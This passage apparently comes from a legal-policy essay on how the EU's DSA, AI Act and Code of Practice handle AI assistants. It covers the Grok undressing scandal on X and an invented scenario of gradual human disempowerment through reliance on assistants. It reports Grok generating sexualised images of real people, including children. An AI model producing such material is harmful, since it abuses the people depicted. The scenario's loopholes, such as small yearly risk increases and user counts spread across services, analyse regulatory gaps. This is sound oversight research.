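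For services like ChatGPT, recital 32 of the Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit "the first point of entry". The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion but do not have to. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and may inspect a company's premises. Both groups of officials work for the Commission. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that every reference to the AI Office now means the Commission.

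Even so, under the same recital, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's safety report to the AI Office contained a survey showing that its users increasingly asked for voting advice, the DSA staff could not use that survey against OpenAI without its consent. They could request it again under the DSA, so the rule may delay them more than it limits their evidence, but they would have to know what to ask for.

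### Grok's images on X

Grok has been part of X since 2024. It writes text, makes images and adds context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, people could use a short instruction to make it undress a real person in a photograph, including a child. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days (LexisNexis, 2026). Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

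On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Its AI Office did not yet have enforcement powers under the AI Act. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). It said that these risks "seem to have materialised" (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*).

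The Commission is examining whether X carried out and submitted a special risk assessment before it released Grok functions with a critical impact, according to ICT Business' *EC Launches Probe Into X Over Grok Issues*. It is much easier to prove that an assessment is missing than that it was badly judged. The Commission also widened its case on X's recommender system, opened in December 2023, to include the switch to a Grok-based system, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. This part of the case is closer to a gradual harm, since a change in how X ranks posts affects what its users read every day, even if it produces no illegal images.

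X's own reports partly support the Commission. Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly reports assessed Grok as a risk, and that they treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages. In one, X described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

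The investigation had not produced a decision more than ten months after it opened. X's December 2025 fine was for other breaches, and Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies for those in July. Vergnolle asks what to expect from the DSA on contested harms if the Commission cannot enforce it on child abuse material, the most clearly illegal content. The speed of one investigation is weak evidence about a whole law, and US pressure on the Commission to enforce it less may also contribute to the delay. But the Romanian case also shows that an obvious harm does not guarantee a quick decision.

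The European Union used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose, and also those where such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate precautions, such as filtering or refusal training. An inspector can check whether a system produces such material by typing in a request. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best response when existing rules already applied to X and the Commission had yet to enforce them.

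### Whether separate assessments miss the combined risk

Hacker and colleagues argue that a model and a platform can together create risks that separate assessments would miss, and they consider Grok a nearly perfect example. They propose a "reciprocal risk analysis", in which a company would examine how AI changes each of the platform's risks, how the platform changes each of the model's risks, and which new risks arise only when the two are combined. Microsoft, for instance, would have to assess the safety of the model behind Bing's chat, how the chat changes what people find, and how wide use turns the model's errors into a problem for society.

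The Grok case supports part of this. A model provider could have left the images out of its AI Act assessment because much weaker models can also undress people in photographs, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. X left Grok out of its DSA assessment. Both reports could therefore omit the harm, with each company having an explanation for its omission. Publishing the images on X then brought them to far more people than a separate app would have.

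Article 34 already required X to assess a new function with a critical impact. If X had included Grok in its assessment and considered what people would do with an image generator in a public feed, it would probably have found the risk without a new assessment method.

News is a better example of a risk that exists only in combination. Suppose an assistant answers political questions well by drawing on 20 regional newspapers, whose readers then gradually stop visiting them. If each paper lost a tenth of its visitors every year, it would have fewer than half left after seven years. Some papers would close, leaving the assistant with less reporting to draw on. For most of that time, testers checking the model would find accurate answers, and moderators checking the search engine would find nothing illegal. Only someone who followed both the answers and the newspapers would see the decline.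 AlgorithmWatch is investigating the start of such a chain at Google, so the risk is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

This makes the proposal worth adopting for slow harms, where the harm comes from the interaction itself. But each company would still analyse only its own model and service. If Google, OpenAI and X each drew readers away from the same newspapers, a careful reciprocal analysis by each company could show a modest effect even if the combined effect were large.

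### The four questions

Article 34 clearly covers the recommender system that X rebuilt around Grok and the political answers that ChatGPT gives when it searches the web. It may also cover ChatGPT's other conversations, depending on how the phrase "related systems" is interpreted. It does not cover the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT when that model runs inside another company's office software.

The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its number of users, not because of any harm, so OpenAI has to look for risks before anything has gone wrong. This is the right order when change is gradual. In the Grok case, the Commission acted after a scandal, when others had already counted the images.

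Harm from an assistant is easier to trace than harm from a social network. OpenAI makes the model, selects the sources and writes the software around them, so it cannot blame a slanted answer on other users, as X can with a post. It would still be hard to separate OpenAI's share of the effect on voters who also use other assistants.

The Commission could require OpenAI to cite a wider range of sources, test its political answers in every official language, or show the parties' own programmes next to its summary. Under the AI Act it could also demand changes to the model. These measures would improve the answers, which may lead people to rely on the assistant more.

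## A slow transfer of decisions to AI, tested against both laws

Bought accounts, teenagers' loss of sleep and illegal images each gave the Commission something specific to object to. A gradual change with no wrongdoing and no single notable event is a harder test for both laws.

### An invented scenario

In this scenario, most of the EU's roughly 450 million residents start getting their news from AI assistants over five years. They also ask assistants which party suits them, how to appeal against a tax bill and how to apply for a building permit. The answers are accurate and cite sources, but fewer and fewer people open them. The share of rules that ministries draft with an assistant rises from one in ten to six in ten. Officials read the drafts, ministers sign them, and parliaments debate those that need a vote. Nobody breaks a law and no model malfunctions.

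In the fifth year, a ministry tries to write a rule on fishing quotas without its AI assistant. This takes eleven weeks instead of the five it once took, because the officials who used to do the work have retired. Elections take place on time, but parties now write their programmes mainly for the assistants that will summarise them. People could still take these decisions back in principle, but doing so gets slower and more expensive every year, which is the kind of loss Kulveit and colleagues describe.

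Much of this would also be an improvement. People who used to vote as a relative advised may now vote on better information, and a small ministry may write clearer rules. A law that covered this scenario would have to deal with a change that most affected people like.

### How much people rely on AI today

Surveys from 2026 suggest that the public is still far from this scenario but moving towards it. The Reuters Institute's yearly report on digital news (2026) used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called them their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

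In the survey, only 4% of respondents said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines. The 4% is less alarming than it looks because it is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of people in those 27 markets used chatbots for news. Somewhat under half of those users therefore say that they check sources regularly, although people may overstate such habits.

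If weekly use for news rises by three points a year, it will reach 25% after five years. If it keeps growing in the same proportion, from 7% to 10% and so on, it will reach about 60%. The invented scenario needs something like the second path, and two years of data cannot show which path use will follow.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, and two others helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. A smaller model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of three dangers: that users form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements, or hand over personal decisions and actions. On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's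 ratings came within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, though a change in who leaves ratings may be one reason.

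The study shows that a provider can measure something like dependence at scale while protecting users' privacy. Its method would hardly detect the scenario, though, because it assesses each conversation separately. Someone who asked for political advice every day for five years and got sound answers would leave about 1,800 harmless transcripts.

Other research looks at lost ability more directly, but with weaker methods. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who depended on chatbots described asking AI before they had thought about a problem, and felt that their abilities were fading, though these are impressions rather than test results. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes measures of dependence and retained skill, and tries them out on simulated people who use AI always, half the time or never. The simulation takes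 the speed at which skills fade as an input, so it can show what to measure but not how fast real people lose skills.

### Ten assistants below the threshold

Suppose that in the scenario ten assistants each have 40 million monthly users in the EU, and that people use one and a half of them on average. Together they reach about 267 million people, or 59% of residents. None of them meets the DSA's threshold of 45 million, and the Commission cannot add them together, because recital 77 in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022) requires a count for "each service individually". The Commission also cannot lower the threshold on its own initiative, because Article 33 allows it to adjust the number only to keep it at 10% of the population, once the population has changed by at least 5%. So nobody has to assess the assistants' effects on civic discourse.

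Now let one assistant grow to 150 million users while total use stays the same. The other nine have just under 28 million each.

| | Ten equal assistants | One large, nine small |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 40 million each | 150 million; about 28 million each |
| Residents reached | 59% | 59% |
| Services above the DSA threshold | None | One |
| Share of all use that Article 34 covers | 0% | 37.5% |

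The Commission can designate the large assistant, and its provider must then assess and mitigate the risks. Suppose the provider makes the assistant show the parties' own programmes before it gives voting advice, and a fifth of its users leave because they find this tedious. If those 30 million people spread evenly over the other nine assistants, each grows to about 31 million users, still well below the threshold. The only company with a legal duty has then lost business, and people still rely on assistants almost as much as before.

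The second version is closer to today's market. ChatGPT's search function is already slightly larger than the large assistant, and some rivals work inside services that the Commission has designated, as Grok does in X. The first version is a worst case, but the market could move towards it if cheap models made it easy to launch new assistants.

Under the AI Act, the same users are grouped by model. If the ten assistants run on three models, one model might serve four assistants with a combined 160 million users. Under the Code of Practice, that model's provider would have to consider all 160 million, even though no single assistant has enough users to trigger the DSA's systemic-risk duties.

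### Five yearly models

Suppose this provider releases a new model every year and tracks one indicator, the share of users who act on political or administrative answers without consulting anything else. Each model is a little better than the last and raises that share by four percentage points. The provider accepts any rise of up to five points over the last approved model.

| Model | Users who consult nothing else | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the first model |
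|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 35% | – | – |
| Year 1 | 39% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Year 2 | 43% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Year 3 | 47% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Year 4 | 51% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Year 5 | 55% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every model passes, and by the end most users check nothing. A fixed ceiling of 45% would have stopped the year 3 model.

Most of the five flagship models would not qualify for the Code's exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The rule, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, also compares benchmark scores, and the provider can disregard minor gains only if they do not materially increase the risk. A yearly flagship normally scores higher, which is partly why people switch to it.

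If four points count as a material increase in the risk, the provider's own figures could rule out the exemption even with unchanged scores. A provider that had never collected such figures would find the exemption easier to claim.

A provider also does not seem able to exempt a series of models by comparing each one with the exempt model before it. A reference model released since the Code's publication must itself have completed the full risk assessment, parts of which an exempt model may have skipped. The next model would then be compared with the last fully assessed one. If that was the year 0 model, the year 3 model would be 12 points above it. If evidence later shows that the reference model was not safe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

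The gradual increase is more likely to pass the full assessment. The provider may write its own criterion for this kind of risk, and the Code does not forbid one that compares each model only with its predecessor. However, the provider must justify why its criteria keep the overall risk acceptable, and the AI Office could reject a criterion that permits unlimited growth in small steps. The yearly review of the provider's framework is unlikely to expose the problem, because it considers how people will use the models over the next 12 months, when the increase would be only another four points.

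The provider might not even need a criterion if it used last year's model as its baseline and concluded that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities.

### The four questions

Imagine that a consumer association complains to the Commission about the scenario, and the providers reply.

The association would first cite the DSA's wording on "foreseeable" effects on civic discourse. Recital 82 adds "democratic processes", and under recital 84 companies should consider lawful information that contributes to a risk. On the ministries, the association would rely on the AI Act's phrase "society as a whole" and the Code's reference to concentration of power. The providers would answer that accurate information improves public debate, and that the Code's drafters dropped human agency from the list.

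The association has the better argument on news and voting advice, because the Commission's findings against TikTok already treat lawful and individually harmless videos as a source of systemic risk. Its argument on the ministries is weaker, because a drafting tool for officials is neither a platform nor a search engine, and the AI Act covers only the part of the risk that the most advanced models make significantly worse. Concentration of power also fits one dominant assistant better than ten equal ones.

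The association could point out that neither law requires an event or threshold. Both treat harm that is hard to reverse as more serious, and the Code encourages providers to extrapolate adoption rates. The providers' best reply is that there is no baseline, because nobody has decided how much reliance is too much. Sharma and colleagues themselves note that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. For example, people who can no longer navigate by the stars have GPS.

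The scam advertising case suggests a partial answer. The Commission used Meta's own four yearly assessments as a baseline and objected that the risk had not fallen. But everyone agrees that there should be less fraud, which isn't true of asking an assistant how to vote. Platforms may also no longer have their early records, because Article 34(3) only obliges them to keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years. In year 5, only those from year 2 onwards are certain to exist, and with the figures in the table they would show a rise of 12 points instead of 20. Signatories of the Code must keep their documentation for at least ten years after a model's release.

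Tracing the harm to one provider is harder still. If ten equal providers together cause a rise of 20 points, an equal split attributes two points to each, but if any one of them withdrew, its users would move to the other nine and the total would hardly change. Each provider can therefore truthfully claim that its own presence makes almost no difference to the rise they cause together.

Other platforms also carry scam advertisements, but the Commission could count those on Meta's services, and it acted against Meta. The Romanian case involves one main platform and a fixed date, yet the Commission has not announced a finding after almost two years. A case about ten assistants and no fixed date would probably take longer, unless the Commission limited it to whether each company had examined its own share.

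On remedies, the association would cite the Commission's demand that TikTok change its basic design. The providers would say that people chose their assistants and benefit from them. Citing recital 86, they would add that companies must weigh freedom of expression when choosing mitigation measures. They would also argue that an order to stop answering political questions would deprive people of information they want.

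Sharma and colleagues' findings slightly weaken the argument from choice. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked disempowering them, and some people who had sent AI-written messages later regretted it. Immediate approval is therefore poor evidence of what people want on reflection. Still, the study mostly concerns personal matters, and a regulator would need much better evidence to override users' choices in politics. The providers also have a practical point that is hard to answer, since no company can bring back a ministry's retired officials.

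### Adding up the providers

Ten separate assessments will miss a combined effect unless somebody puts them together. In banking, the European Systemic Risk Board oversees the whole system. The AI Office could do something similar for assistants, because signatories of the Code already send it their model reports. A yearly overview of how many people use the models in total, and for what, would need more staff but no new law. The office would have to publish totals that did not reveal any company's confidential figures.

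The DSA also offers a route through codes of conduct. Under recital 88, companies whose services share a risk should cooperate. If a significant systemic risk concerns several designated services, Article 45(2) allows the Commission to invite their providers, together with smaller ones, to draw up a code with regular reporting. Such codes should include performance indicators. A code could bring in the nine small assistants, though their providers could decline. But if all ten assistants were equal in size, none would be designated. If one were large, the Commission could reach several designated services only by counting those with AI built in, such as Google Search and X.

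Legislators could instead set a threshold for a whole category, so that duties applied once assistants together reached, say, half the population. This would cover the ten equal assistants. But a start-up with 500,000 users could then acquire duties because its rivals had grown, so the rule would need a minimum size. A minimum of ten million users would still cover all the assistants in both versions of the scenario.

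### Indicators, researchers and a revised Code

Any such assessment needs an indicator that separates convenient reliance from reliance that makes people lose control. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence", meaning dependence that people can observe, that suits their role, and that leaves them the abilities they still need. For example, a pensions official needs to be able to calculate a pension, though a voter may never need to. The paper does not settle which abilities people should keep, so Griffin's objection that such choices are political still applies.

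*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a more practical test, which is whether people could still reverse the delegation in practice. Its suggestions include independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over, all of which an organisation can check. For example, a ministry could write one rule a year without its AI assistant and record how long it took. In the scenario, the time would have risen from five weeks to eleven, and the trend might have been visible by the third year, when some experienced officials were still there to train successors. Neither the DSA nor Article 55 of the AI Act could require this exercise, because they bind the companies and not the ministry.

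Vetted researchers could supply part of the baseline for voters by using Article 40 of the DSA to request the monthly share of conversations about voting in each language and how often users open a cited page. They would have to publish the results free of charge. If they requested the same figures every year, they would soon have a series that did not depend on what the company chose to report.

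This right applies only to designated services, so researchers would get no data in the version with ten equal assistants, and data on 37.5% of use in the other. The Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their models. Evaluators can use that access to test what a model can do, but researchers would need separate figures to learn what millions of people do with it.

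The Code would be the easiest text to change. When its safety chapter appeared in July 2025, its chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. A revision could require providers to compare each model with both a fixed early model and the latest one, and to look five years ahead for risks that build up slowly. It could also require them to monitor reliance after release.

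Companies would probably object that nobody agrees on how to measure reliance, and because the Code is voluntary, they could refuse to sign the new version. A duty to report a few figures, without any ceiling, would partly answer the objection about measurement and at least create a baseline. The duty would be useful only if it started early, because a baseline set in year 4 of the scenario would record 51% as the normal level.

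### Human oversight of high-risk uses

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems address whether people keep control of particular decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. For the uses listed in Annex III, these rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*.

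Little of the scenario would fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Annex III includes systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026), a comment by the European Partnership for Democracy on the Commission's draft guidance, stresses this category's importance for election integrity. But a general assistant is intended to answer questions, and its provider would deny that it aims to influence elections, even if the assistant affected more votes than all campaign tools combined. *Recital 62* also excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

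Annex III also leaves out ministries' use of AI to draft rules, although it does list deciding who qualifies for a public benefit. Under Article 6(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, even a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the decision.

The European Commission has made this exception harder to use. In one of its examples, a tool for courts combines several functions, including one that suggests text for the final decision. The Commission assesses the functions together, even though some might seem preparatory on their own. The same reasoning would apply to a ministry's tool that researches, drafts and checks a rule, if the Act covered such tools.

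Even where the rules apply, they may not preserve the skill people need to oversee AI. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven division of responsibility between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. A provider can build in a warning about over-reliance, but only the employer can give officials the time and training to act on it.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds that overseers learn to judge a task by doing it, and the system now does it for them. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though they had the information to notice. Those studies support the point about misplaced trust, but are weaker evidence that skills fade over years, which the article argues mainly by example. Either way, the article sensibly proposes that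 overseers should have to demonstrate that they can override the system, and should regularly work without it, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot.

Regulators would then need a way to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that a ministry had appointed an overseer. In an experiment, regulators could plant errors in 100 drafts and count how many the officials caught. If the officials caught 80 in the first year and 45 in the fifth, the ministry would have evidence of a loss of oversight that no incident report would contain.

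Article 7 of the AI Act allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III within the areas it already covers, one of which is democratic processes. Using AI for official drafting could perhaps qualify, but the Commission would have to show a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights comparable to that of the uses already listed, which is difficult when the drafts are good. The change would also not help voters who rely on an assistant to choose a party, since nobody can require citizens to practise choosing without one.
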